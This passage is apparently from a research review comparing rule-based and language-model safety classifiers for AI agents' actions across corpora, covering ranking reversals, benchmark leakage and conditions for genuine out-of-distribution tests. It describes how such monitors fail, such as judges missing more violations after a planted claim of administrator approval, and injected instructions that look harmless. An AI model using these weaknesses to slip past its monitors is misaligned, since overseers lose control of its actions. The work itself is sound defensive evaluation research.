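The remaining explanations are that rules were missing and that rules handle some threats badly, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Missing rules account for at least part of the collapse, since the pack caught 17 of the 46 dangerous actions that the original rules had missed. Yang has described the original rules' coverage inconsistently. In June, Yang stressed that the 170 rules already dealt with cloud accounts, clusters and databases, so the test was fair to them. In October, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* described the third corpus as a domain that the default rules do not cover. If the October description is right, part of the collapse is unsurprising, because the rules were tested on a domain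 they didn't cover.

### Is the limit structural?

Yang's claim is certainly true in one sense. When an engineer and a thief type the same command to read stored credentials, a rule based only on the command must give both the same verdict, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

The same goes for a judge that sees only the command. It may be far better at understanding text and inferring intent from it, but both cases in each such pair have the same text. Any classifier that uses only the text will get at least one of them wrong, unless its answers vary and it happens to guess right.

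This sets an upper limit on the number of identical pairs in the corpus. Opus made 4 errors on databases, 4 on software packages and 6 on monitoring, so these three categories contain at most 14 such pairs. The rules made 41 errors in the same categories, and at least 27 of those were avoidable in principle because the text differed enough to allow a correct verdict.

When actions differ in their text, the limit on rules is practical. A regular expression can match any finite list of commands, so a rule writer who had seen the 189 cases could have separated all the ones that aren't identical. But rule writers can't foresee every address a thief might use or every way to copy a table out of a database. A language model can apply general knowledge of such things without anyone writing it down first. That is a good reason to prefer a language-model judge for this kind of threat, but it rests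 on how well rules generalise and how much work they take. One rule pack's results can't prove that rules could never separate these actions.

Yang has some better evidence for the twin problem. One experiment stored past actions with their correct verdicts and gave each new action the verdict of the most similar stored one. This was right about 58% of the time on the 98 intent-dependent cases, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. A neural measure of similarity did no better than comparing raw text. Similar wording therefore barely helped predict whether an action was dangerous. But the corpus was so small that the most similar stored action may often not have been very similar.

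*trajectory-judge* (2026) describes another rule engine, a checker with eight rules that missed every fault of two types in the records of AI agents. It missed one type because no rule covered the order in which an agent must use its tools, and the other because no rule checked the agent's reply. A rule about tool order, written afterwards, caught all 50 faults of the first type with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the checker had passed. A score of zero can therefore come from a missing rule, and a rule added to fix it may still flag too many runs to be usable.

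Judges also respond to a policy's wording, not just its meaning. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek judge repeatedly rated it safe for an agent to republish copyrighted health information. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the safety policy in the passive voice, but changed to unsafe after two other rewordings meant to preserve the policy's meaning.

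To tell identical twins apart, a judge needs more context, such as the user's request or the agent's earlier steps. In the DeepSeek rerun in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, showing the judge the human-written descriptions of the 189 cases removed all 5 of its misses and cut its false alarms from 13 to 5. But a description written for a benchmark can give the answer away. Of the 560 dangerous cases in the three corpora, 126 had a description containing a revealing word, so some of the improvement may come from reading the label in another form. A real agent under an attacker's control would also be unlikely to supply such an honest description.

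### Whether the third corpus favoured the judges

All three corpora come from the project that built the rules, so this isn't a test by outsiders. The 189 cases are still independent in the sense that matters most for the rules, because Yang built them separately from the rule set and checked them for leakage. But Yang had a stake in the June paper's results, since the new version of AgentTrust it presents relies heavily on a judge, just as the May version relied on rules.

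Dropping every case where the two sets of labels disagreed could have widened the judges' lead over the rules, because it removed unclear cases. Of the 31 disagreements, 21 were between "allow" and "warn" and 10 were between "warn" and "block", and judges do badly near those borders. But Opus would still have led the rules by 72% to 56% if Yang had kept all 35 discarded cases, and Opus had got every one wrong and the rules every one right.

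The use of a language model to write the cases is harder to assess. A model may write attacks that other models easily recognise because the harmful purpose is clearer than a real attacker would make it, and a human who relabels the finished cases can't correct that. It may also tend to agree with those models about what deserves a warning. There was no comparison with human-written cases from the same domain in either June or October.

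A test on another team's data suggests that the judges' results on the 189 cases were unusually good. For *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of command-line code from RedCode-Exec, a public benchmark. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges between 60% and 73%, counting a warning or a referral to a human as a miss. The judges did better than the rules, as they had on the 189 cases, but by a much smaller margin. RedCode-Exec has no safe cases, and Yang scored every piece of code as something to block, so part of the judges' poor result may come from a stricter standard. Even so, the miss rate of about 5% for a good judge in the June paper would have been a very poor guide to these results.

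The judges' scores also depend on how the researcher collects them. Yang had collected the earlier Claude and GPT-5.5 verdicts in batches of 90 cases, without recording the exact model version. In October, Yang repeated the Claude tests in smaller batches and fixed the model versions to those in the earlier notes. Over all three corpora, Opus 4.8 missed 72 of the 560 dangerous actions, up from 48, and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 76 of the 379 safe ones, up from 6. The instructions also differed slightly, so the cause of these changes isn't clear.

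GPT-5.5's results also depend on how one counts referrals to a human. It referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The difference matters to an operator with nobody available to review commands.

Swings of this size could well change the order of the judges, and perhaps the rules' lead of 4 or 5 points on the first two corpora. They are less likely to change the result on the third, where the best judge, Opus, leads by 70 cases out of 189. When Yang compared batches of ten with single cases, about one verdict in ten changed. Even if every such change on the 189 cases went against Opus, it would lose about 19 cases.

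### Combining rules and judges

If each classifier does better on different traffic, it makes sense to use both. Yang first tried this in May, having a DeepSeek judge check every action that the rules did not block and taking the more severe of the two verdicts. On the 300 cases, missed dangerous actions fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but flagged safe actions rose from 2.3% to 9.0%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%. Yang pointed out that the combination could still be the better choice where a missed attack does much more harm than an interruption.

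The June version lets the judge make a verdict stricter only if its stated confidence is above a threshold. With Sonnet as the judge, this raised accuracy on the 630 cases from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut missed dangerous actions from 6.1% to 0.9%, with no extra false alarms. Yang set each provider's threshold by hand, and the published figure comes from the best operating point for that corpus, so it is probably a little too high. All four judges Yang tried in this role improved on the rules alone.

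On the 189 cases, the same design reached about 78%, against 85% for the best judge alone. It did worse because the judge can add an alarm but can't cancel one. The rules had wrongly flagged 13 of the 58 safe actions, and all 13 stayed flagged.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* finds a similar reversal when it compares whole combinations. On the 630 cases, a rule set paired with a judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons, if a referral to a human counts as a miss. On the 189 cases, it beat them in one of the 12. The extra rule pack would have added nothing to a system that already had judges, because all four judges caught each of the 17 dangerous actions that the pack newly caught on the 189 cases.

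Yang therefore proposes switching between two arrangements depending on the traffic. In the first, for familiar traffic, the rules determine the verdict and the judge can only add alarms. In the second, for unfamiliar traffic, the judge determines the verdict and the rules' output is advisory. With Opus as the judge, the first arrangement scores 97.9% on the 630 cases, compared with 91.0% for Opus alone. On the 189 cases, letting the judge lead gains about 7 points. Misjudging the traffic therefore lowers accuracy by about 7 points either way. An operator who can't tell the two kinds of traffic apart would get higher accuracy from the first arrangement if more than half of the traffic is familiar, and from the second otherwise.

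But the proposal requires a way to recognise unfamiliar traffic, which Yang doesn't describe. In the experiment, Yang knew which corpus each action came from. Low confidence from the rules can't serve as the signal, because AgentTrust allows any action in which it finds nothing suspicious, so it treats an attack that no rule covers just like a harmless action. A monitor such as Leong's checks a stream of prompts for a change, but AgentTrust has to classify each command before it runs, and the first unfamiliar command may be the one that does the damage.

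## Evidence on when rankings hold and when they reverse

In the AgentTrust experiment, the rules dropped from first place to last when the corpus changed. The best-known studies that run the same classifiers on an old and a new test set are about image recognition, and they mostly find that accuracy falls but the ranking holds. Anyone choosing a safety classifier needs to know which result to expect.

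### Image classifiers usually keep their order

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets built to match the originals for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with more than one extra point on the new one, so the most accurate models lost the least. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning on the old test.

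This was a mild shift, because the researchers tried to repeat the original process. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*. In-distribution accuracy closely predicted out-of-distribution accuracy on satellite images, wildlife photographs, several variants of the two benchmarks and a synthetic task about object positions. The relation held across model designs, training settings, amounts of data and training times, and was tighter than existing theory predicts. It was weaker on some artificially corrupted images and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images.

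Even a tight relation lets close competitors swap places. Suppose accuracy on the new test follows a straight line with slope b, and each model lands above or below the line by a random amount with standard deviation s. If two models are g points apart on the old test, the chance that they swap is

P(swap) = Φ( −b·g / (s√2) )

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. With b = 1 and s = 1 point, models that are 3 points apart swap 1.7% of the time, and models half a point apart swap 36% of the time. A chart of 100 models between 40% and 90% accuracy could look like a nearly perfect line and still say little about the top two.

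Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on several real datasets, higher in-distribution accuracy came with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, at least beyond some point. They also point out that researchers often use in-distribution scores to decide which models to keep, and in such cases they discard the models that would have done best on new data. Some of the earlier evidence for stable rankings may therefore reflect which models were kept. A safety team that drops candidates after one held-out split could likewise discard the classifiers that would do best on independently built data.

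A ranking based on averages can also reverse for individual attacks. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared how often language models give harmful answers. HarmBench uses 16 attack methods to test whether models will comply with harmful requests, and for 14 of those methods, the model that was safest overall was not the safest.

However, counting such reversals proves little. When Bhatti and Vaddina simulated equally safe models, chance alone made 99.2% of pairs swap places on at least one of 16 attacks. The figure for real models was 43.8%, lower because many pairs differ enough in quality to keep their order. A better comparison simulates models that each have one overall strength and attacks that each have one overall difficulty, with only sampling noise added. On HarmBench, particular combinations of model and attack accounted for 18.5% of the variation, compared with about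 6.5% in this simulation, so some models really are weak against particular attacks. On SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, noise could explain 84% of the apparent effect.

### Why this may not carry over to rules and judges

Image models tend to make the same mistakes, while AgentTrust's rules and judges had few mistakes in common. Miller and colleagues' results do not imply that a rule list and a judge would fall on the same line.

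The ImageNet test is in-distribution for every model trained on ImageNet, but the AgentTrust developer's corpora were in-distribution only for the rules, since the judges were not trained or tuned on them. Results on those corpora therefore compare the rules' in-distribution score with the judges' out-of-distribution score. If the rules lead a judge by 4 points there, and familiarity with the corpus adds 5 points to their score, the judge will lead by 1 point on a corpus new to both, even though neither system's underlying ability has changed.

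When judges are compared with each other, they should behave more like the image models, and limited evidence suggests they do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) scored seven general models as judges on two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentHarm (a set of harmful and harmless agent tasks).

| Judge | AUC on InjecAgent | AUC on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 0.88 |
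| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.7, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order. The two weakest judges rank the same on both benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B ties for first on one benchmark and comes fifth on the other. But only 0.02 separates the top five on InjecAgent, and that test has only 17 harmless instructions, so the order among those five is mostly noise.

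### Rules and learned classifiers on other hospitals' notes

An older comparison of hand-written rules and learned classifiers comes from medical text. Software that processes patient records has to interpret "no wheezing" as meaning that the patient isn't wheezing. NegEx, a widely used rule set, looks for trigger phrases such as "no" near a medical term. Published scores for detecting negation were so high that many people considered the task solved.

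In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) tested that belief on four collections of medical text. They ran NegEx unchanged and compared it with a learned classifier that used nearby words, sentence structure and a list of negation cues. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for finding negated terms.

| Classifier | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
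| NegEx rules | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Learned from SHARP | 93.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Learned from i2b2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Learned from MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| Learned from the NegEx test set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Learned from the three other corpora | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

The NegEx test set comes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and the rules' developers had worked with reports from that center. The rules scored 95.3 on this test set and between 62.3 and 82.1 elsewhere.

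The classifier trained on SHARP beats the rules by 31 points on SHARP's own test cases but loses to them on the other three corpora, a ranking reversal in the opposite direction to AgentTrust's. The loss on NegEx is unsurprising because that test set favours the rules. The 10-point loss on MiPACQ is not statistically significant, but the 1.4-point loss on the much larger i2b2 test set is.

The fairest comparison is between the rules and the classifier trained on the NegEx test set, since both started from Pittsburgh reports. On the other three corpora, the rules score 3.7, 1.0 and 0.7 points higher, and only the difference on i2b2 is significant. So the rules lost about as much as a classifier trained on similar material, perhaps slightly less. Moving to new text lowered both scores, and it made little difference that the rules were written by hand.

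Training on several sources helped the learned classifier on two of the corpora. When trained on the three other collections, it beat the rules by 17 points on SHARP and by 2 on i2b2, and both differences were significant. On the NegEx test set, the classifier scored 69.9 when trained on the pooled data and 95.4 when trained on i2b2 alone, possibly because i2b2 and the NegEx test set both contain Pittsburgh notes.

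More training data from a single source mostly improved results on that source. As Wu and colleagues added i2b2 training data, the score on i2b2's own test kept rising throughout, while the scores on SHARP and MiPACQ levelled off after about a fifth of the data.

Two differences between the test sets exaggerate the drop in the rules' F1. Negated terms make up 20.7% of the NegEx test set but only 4.2% of SHARP's test cases, which alone would lower an F1 of 95.3 to about 85. The labels also differ, as "afebrile" (without fever) counts as a negated term in i2b2 but not in the other three collections. Comparisons within a column avoid the first problem, since every classifier is tested on the same cases.

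Other tests of NegEx also show that its accuracy depends on the text, but a different kind of text does not always lower it. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, its precision was 84.5% on discharge summaries and averaged 97% on ten other kinds of clinical text. On pathology reports, precision ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section of the report. A later study of radiology reports, *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, found that both a rule-based tool (NegBio) and a learned one (NegBERT) generalised too poorly to use without local adaptation.

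Software that removes names and other identifiers from patient records faces the same difficulty. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* warns that rules may not suit notes with different patterns. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, trained and tested learned systems, from off-the-shelf to fully customised, on pairs of datasets, because doubts about how such systems would perform on new data had kept hospitals from using them. *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents* tested five existing tools with their default settings on the agency's notes and reported good precision for learned systems. However, precision does not measure how many names a system misses, and those are the errors that expose patients.

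### A safety task in which every method fell

PAN 2026, a set of shared competitions in text analysis, included a safety task with a large shift between training and test data built into it. Given a user's query and an AI model's reasoning in response, the classifier had to decide whether the reasoning was safe. The training texts averaged 40 to 56 steps in a single language, while the test texts averaged 5 steps and covered more than 15 languages.

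*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports scores for four methods on a validation set from the training source and on the official test. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for safe cases and the F1 for unsafe cases.

| Method | Validation | Test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained on the task | 0.834 | 0.448 | 0.386 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
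| Hand-written search for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 | 0.274 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 | 0.140 |

Condrey describes an inverse relation between validation and test scores, and says that the method with the best validation score, XLM-RoBERTa, had the lowest test score. The table contradicts both statements. XLM-RoBERTa came second of the four on the test. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks, each d here is 1, and the rank correlation is

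ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) ) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6

Four methods are too few to establish a positive relation between validation and test scores, but the results don't show a negative one. The better a method did in validation, the more its score fell on the test, and two pairs of adjacently ranked methods swapped places. For example, a method based on word counts went from 4 points behind the far larger XLM-RoBERTa to 5 points ahead.

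The search for refusals had the lowest test score of the four, 0.350, even though it used hand-written rules. A classifier that gave every case the same label would score 0.333 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so this score could mean that the rules no longer separated the two at all.

Condrey explains such falls with the fire rate, the share of test cases in which a feature takes a value other than its default (for a rule, the share of cases it matches). The clearest example comes from a related task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had marked its answers with "Final Answer:", and a feature that detects this marker fired on 93.6% of the training cases and 0% of the test cases. A feature that never fires on the test data can't help classify it, however well it separates the training data.

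Calculating a fire rate doesn't require labels, so an operator could check it on new traffic before trusting a classifier there. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, even a good set of blocking rules will match almost nothing in ordinary traffic, and its low fire rate will look the same as a useless set's. Comparing fire rates on attacks from the new source would be more informative.

Features can also have a high fire rate on the test data and still do little to separate the classes there. In the same task, Condrey added seven features that describe vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once. They fired on every test case because they have a value for any text. They raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

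Condrey did better on the safety task by splitting the question in two. The system first used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the user's query as harmful or not. It then searched the reasoning for a refusal, using more than 100 hand-written patterns in 22 languages. It labelled a case unsafe if the query was classified as harmful and no pattern matched. The system scored 0.640 on the test, well above all four methods in the table and above an ensemble of five language models, which scored 0.551.

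In this design the patterns only had to recognise refusals, which use fairly few phrases in each language, and Condrey had written patterns for many languages in advance. The language model did the part that requires understanding what someone wants. The combination has no validation score, so we can't tell whether its rank would have changed. Condrey worked out the theory behind these results after seeing the scores, so it is a reasonable explanation but still needs to be tested on other data.

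### Rules about wording and rules about facts

Refusal patterns and NegEx both match wording. Rules can also check facts, such as whether a customer has confirmed a change or whether a bank account appears in the user's payment history. Rephrasing a request doesn't alter those facts, so these rules should hold up better when only the wording changes.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that turns a written company policy into rules of this kind. A language model drafts the rules, and automatic checks repair or reject the faulty ones. When an agent tries to use a tool, the rules check the request against facts from earlier tool results and the user's messages, but not against the agent's own assertions.

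On a simulated airline help desk, 66.3% of the agent's attempts to change something, such as a booking, broke the policy when no rules were in force. With the rules, 2.6% of the executed changes broke it (3 of 116). When Yu and colleagues applied the same rules to a different agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, its violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1% and it completed more of its tasks.

The second result comes from only 2 violations in 28 calls, so the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 23%, all of it far below 86.9%. The rules kept most of their effect even though a different model was choosing the actions and probably making different mistakes.

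The wording of an attack matters little to such rules, as a bank assistant in the same paper shows. The attacks had nine goals, but for seven of them the deciding question was whether the user had named the target of the change. Three rules covered all nine goals, and the share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero. The rules also blocked some legitimate work. One user asked the assistant to pay a bill, and the rules blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

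The two airline tests used different agents but the same policy, tools and simulated customers. Rules that refer to a tool's inputs by name would need rewriting for another airline's software, and Yu and colleagues compiled new ones for each type of business. Their experiment suggests that fact-based rules still work when phrasing and the agent's habits change, but it doesn't show whether they would rank above a judge after a change of tools.

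Many safety policies also contain conditions that can't be checked against a record. In Ray's example, an assistant may not email personal information to unapproved recipients. Checking the recipient against a list is simple, but deciding whether the message contains personal information requires a judge. Judges are sensitive to wording, and when Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The claim would not have affected a cap on daily transfers, which depends only on amounts and recipients.

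### Llama Guard on two sets of violations

Safety training doesn't make a classifier accurate on every kind of violation. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, on two datasets. On 60 agent actions that Ray had put together, it caught 85% of the violations and flagged 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the attack goals and flagged 10% of the user tasks.

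The false-positive rate hardly changed, so a stricter threshold alone doesn't account for the lost detections. Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful content, and many AgentDojo attacks don't contain any. They contain instructions for ordinary-looking actions that are wrong only because an attacker requested them.

The two sets differ in more than the type of violation. The first contains complete tool calls, while the second contains instructions without the surrounding conversation. An instruction in the second set counts as a violation because of who gave it, which the text often doesn't reveal. General judges also did worse on the second set. The AUC of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.998 to about 0.81, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.98 to about the same level, so the larger model's small lead nearly disappeared. AgentDojo also supplies only 35 violations, so the true detection rate could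 be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The comparison is good evidence against assuming that a safety product covers a new kind of violation, but weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the task itself partly changed.

### What a wrong choice costs

Reversals matter only as far as the worse classifier causes more harm. Bhatti and Vaddina measured this for a related decision, the choice of which language model should answer users' requests. They picked the model with the least harm on one part of the data, measured its harm on another part, and subtracted the harm of whichever model turned out to be safest there. For a choice between two models, this selection cost is

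selection cost = P(wrong choice) × average extra harm when the choice is wrong

One study tested choices between pairs of models on 393 harmful requests from the benchmark HELM Safety. With the requests split at random, the choice was wrong for 6% of pairs, and a wrong choice added 0.04 to the harm rate. When whole categories of requests were held out, so that the chosen model was tested on types of harm not used to select it, 21% of choices were wrong, and each added 0.20 on average. Averaged over all pairs, the increase in harm rate from wrong choices was more than fifteen times as large as with the random split.

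The table shows how many extra harmful answers per 100 requests result from the choice between two models, for all seven collections in the study. The held-out groups are categories of harm or methods of attack, depending on the collection.

| Collection | Random split | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, HarmBench requests | 0.26 | 4.54 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
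| HarmBench with 16 attack methods | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| HELM Safety, XSTest prompts | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| HELM Safety, SimpleSafetyTests | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| XSTest with human labels | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the first collection has a large loss, and much of it comes from the copyright category. Without that category, the difference between the two kinds of split on that collection's requests falls from 4.1 to 1.1 per 100. With all 44 models to choose from, the loss in the first row rises to 11.3 per 100, but that figure depends on who labels the answers, and it was 1.2 when a single GPT judge labeled them.

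Bhatti and Vaddina wrote down several predictions before computing the results, and some failed. They expected held-out groups to add a clear penalty on all seven collections, by a test fixed in advance, but only the first three showed one. They expected a penalty of at least 2 per 100 on AIR-Bench, and it was 0.53. On a benchmark of general accuracy, they expected held-out datasets to make the penalty at least five times as large. It was eight times as large for two models and seven times for three, but 4.8 times for five and 1.4 times for all twenty.

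Bhatti and Vaddina predicted that the loss from choosing the wrong model would be larger where the order of the models varied more from group to group, but the correlation was −0.03. HarmBench helps explain this. Its safest model overall is not the safest on 14 of 16 attacks, yet the loss is only 0.19 per 100. Models that often change order may be nearly equal, in which case choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A single reversal between very different classifiers can matter far more. A developer who chose the AgentTrust rules over Claude Opus 4.8 because of results on the 630-case corpus would have lost 37 points of accuracy on the 189 separate cases.

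### When a reversal is likely

A ranking is most likely to reverse when developers tuned only one of the two classifiers on data from the same source as the test. In AgentTrust that classifier was the rule set, and in the medical study it was the SHARP classifier. Both lost their lead on data from other sources. Either rules or a learned classifier can have this advantage, so you can predict which way the ranking will move from which data each classifier's developers worked with, but not from the type of classifier.

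Rankings are more likely to reverse when the systems compared are of different kinds. A lead that would be reassuring between two similar models may mean little between a rule set and a language model. The SHARP classifier's score relative to the rules shifted by 33 to 41 points between its own corpus and the other three, so the AgentTrust rules' 4- or 5-point lead over the best judge was weak evidence that they would stay ahead on other data. Two judges that differ by 30 points, like the best and worst in Ray's comparison, will probably keep their order on most tests of the same task.

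A ranking can also reverse when the new source lacks something that only one of the classifiers needs. This happened in the PAN test to features based on one model's habits, and it would happen to the NOMOS rules on a source with new tools. A developer can often foresee this kind of reversal by listing what each classifier depends on (a language, a format, a particular tool) and checking whether the new source has it.

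Changing the labels can also reverse a ranking. A classifier that follows one hospital's convention on "afebrile" will lose points at a hospital that uses a different convention. The AgentTrust judges similarly lost points where their judgments of what deserves a warning differed from the developer's.

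## What counts as a genuine out-of-distribution test

An out-of-distribution test needs a corpus that is both new to the classifier and different from its development data. Next month's email from the company that supplied the development data would be new but hardly different. The developers' own translation of that data would be different, but they have already seen every case in it. The conditions for independence stop information from passing between the classifier and the test, and the conditions for shift ensure that the cases come from a different source while the classifier's task stays the same.

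### Conditions for independence

The developers must freeze everything that can change the classifier's verdicts before anyone who works on it sees the cases. This includes the rules or weights, a judge's prompt and model version, the threshold, and the code that turns a model's reply into a label. If the developers change anything after the test, the corpus becomes development data for the next version.

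The people who collect or write the cases shouldn't know how the classifier works, because that knowledge can raise or lower the score. A rule author will tend to write attacks using commands that the rules already match, often without meaning to. A competitor who has read the rules can write attacks that avoid them.

A comparison is unfair if its cases were chosen because one of the classifiers gets them wrong. Suppose a rule set and a judge are each right on 80% of 1,000 cases and make their errors independently. If the tester keeps only the 200 cases that the rules got wrong, the rules score 0% and the judge still scores about 80%. Collections of past incidents often have this fault, because an attack usually becomes an incident only if the classifier in use at the time missed it. Testers can use such a collection to check whether a new classifier would have caught what the old one missed,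 but not to decide which is better overall.

Someone has to search for overlap between the test cases and the development data. Exact duplicates are easy to find, but shared templates and attacks copied from the same public list are harder to spot, and they also help the classifier on the test. A text search can also miss cases that express the same idea in different words, so if the test is meant to cover new kinds of danger, people or a language model have to check whether the development data contains any case of that kind.

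The labellers must not see any classifier's verdict before they decide. If 30 of 200 cases are borderline and the labellers accept whatever verdict they see, the classifier that produced those verdicts is scored as correct on all 30. A competitor that agrees with it on half of them is scored as correct on only 15, and so falls 7.5 percentage points behind just because the labellers saw the other classifier's verdicts.

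### Conditions for shift

The test cases must come from a process that differs from the one that produced the training data in a way the tester can identify, such as different authors, another company or a later period. The tester needs to identify the difference because the result applies mainly to shifts of that kind.

The task must stay the same, unlike in a test that runs a detector of planted instructions on hate speech.

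The labels must follow the same safety policy, which is harder to arrange with public data. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It also has an intermediate label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) averages the results from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The better mode differs between benchmarks, so their labels evidently follow different standards for what is unsafe. Picking the mode this way also breaks the condition about freezing, since an operator has to choose one before seeing any labels.

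In a genuine out-of-distribution test, the safe cases have to come from the new source as well as the dangerous ones. If a tester takes new attacks from a second company and harmless email from the first, a classifier that flags anything unfamiliar will get a perfect score, even though it would also flag most of the second company's ordinary mail.

Leakage and tuning usually raise a classifier's score, while a change of task or policy usually lowers it. A high score on a leaky benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the classifier generalizes, but a low score still suggests that it doesn't. If the task has changed, a low score is weak evidence of poor generalization.

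### Borderline cases

| Test | Independent of the classifier? | Shifted? |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the development collection | Partly, if nobody looked at it | No |
| Paraphrase of the development data | No | In wording only |
| Translation of the development data | No | In language only |
| Corpus by the rules' author, written after freezing the rules | Partly | Depends on the author |
| Public benchmark older than the model | Unknown | Usually |

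A clean random split can satisfy the conditions about freezing and blind labels, and it is a good test of whether the developers overfitted to particular cases. It never satisfies the conditions for distribution shift, because it shares senders, templates and labelling habits with the development data.

Every case in a paraphrased or translated corpus is derived from one the developers saw. The corpus contains the same threats in the same proportions, so it can't reveal a threat the developers never thought of. The tester does know exactly what changed, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did when they translated requests to agents. Such a corpus is therefore useful for testing one cause of failure, but it gives a poor estimate of accuracy on somebody else's traffic.

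If the rules' author freezes the rules before writing a test corpus, the corpus can't influence them, so its score is valid for cases that this author would write. But the rules still influence the corpus, because the author remembers which threats seemed important and has the same blind spots as before. AgentTrust's 630-case corpus had this weakness even apart from the patches. Filling the corpus with strange cases to make it harder does shift the distribution, but a reader can't tell whether those cases resemble any that the author didn't invent.

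An old public benchmark is the most common of the five. It may not be independent of the classifier, even though its creators usually never saw the classifier. The classifier's developers may have trained on the benchmark or used its scores to choose between versions. Even if they avoided it, they may have used a dataset that copied from it. PIGuard's published training data, for example, contains most of the attack texts from a benchmark used to test prompt injection detectors. An outsider who can't see the training data can treat the score as a rough upper limit on how well the classifier does on new data.

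### Ten guard models on 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that generalization should be the primary measure for guard models, and that IBM's model may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new attacks.

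The two sets differ in their mix of labels. The new set contains 135 prompts that a guard model should refuse and 10 that it should allow. According to the paper's stated totals, the public set contains 800 to refuse and 500 to allow. A classifier that allows everything would score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, so it would appear to have a generalization gap of 31.6 points. A classifier that refuses everything would appear to improve from 61.5% to 93.1%.

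The rows of the dataset table add up to 610 safe prompts and 1,545 prompts altogether, but the stated totals are 510 and 1,445. The stated totals are probably right, because they reproduce the published results. For example, LlamaGuard-3-8B correctly classified 97.3% of the safe prompts and 21.8% of the harmful ones. With 510 safe and 935 harmful prompts, its overall accuracy is 48.4%, as published. With 610 safe prompts, it would be 51.6%.

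If a model's accuracy on safe prompts, s, and on harmful prompts, r, are the same in both sets, its overall accuracy still falls by

(0.385 − 0.069) × (s − r)

because 38.5% of the public prompts are safe and only 6.9% of the new ones. For LlamaGuard-3-8B this comes to 23.9 points, nearly all of its published gap of 26.2. For Qwen3Guard, which was right on about 91% of safe prompts and 90% of harmful public ones, it comes to less than half a point.

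Comparing recall avoids the problem. The paper has no separate results for the ten new safe prompts, but a model must have classified between 0 and 10 of them correctly, which limits its recall to a narrow range. The last column is the share of all safe prompts, old and new, that the model failed to allow.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new | Safe prompts wrong |
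|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |
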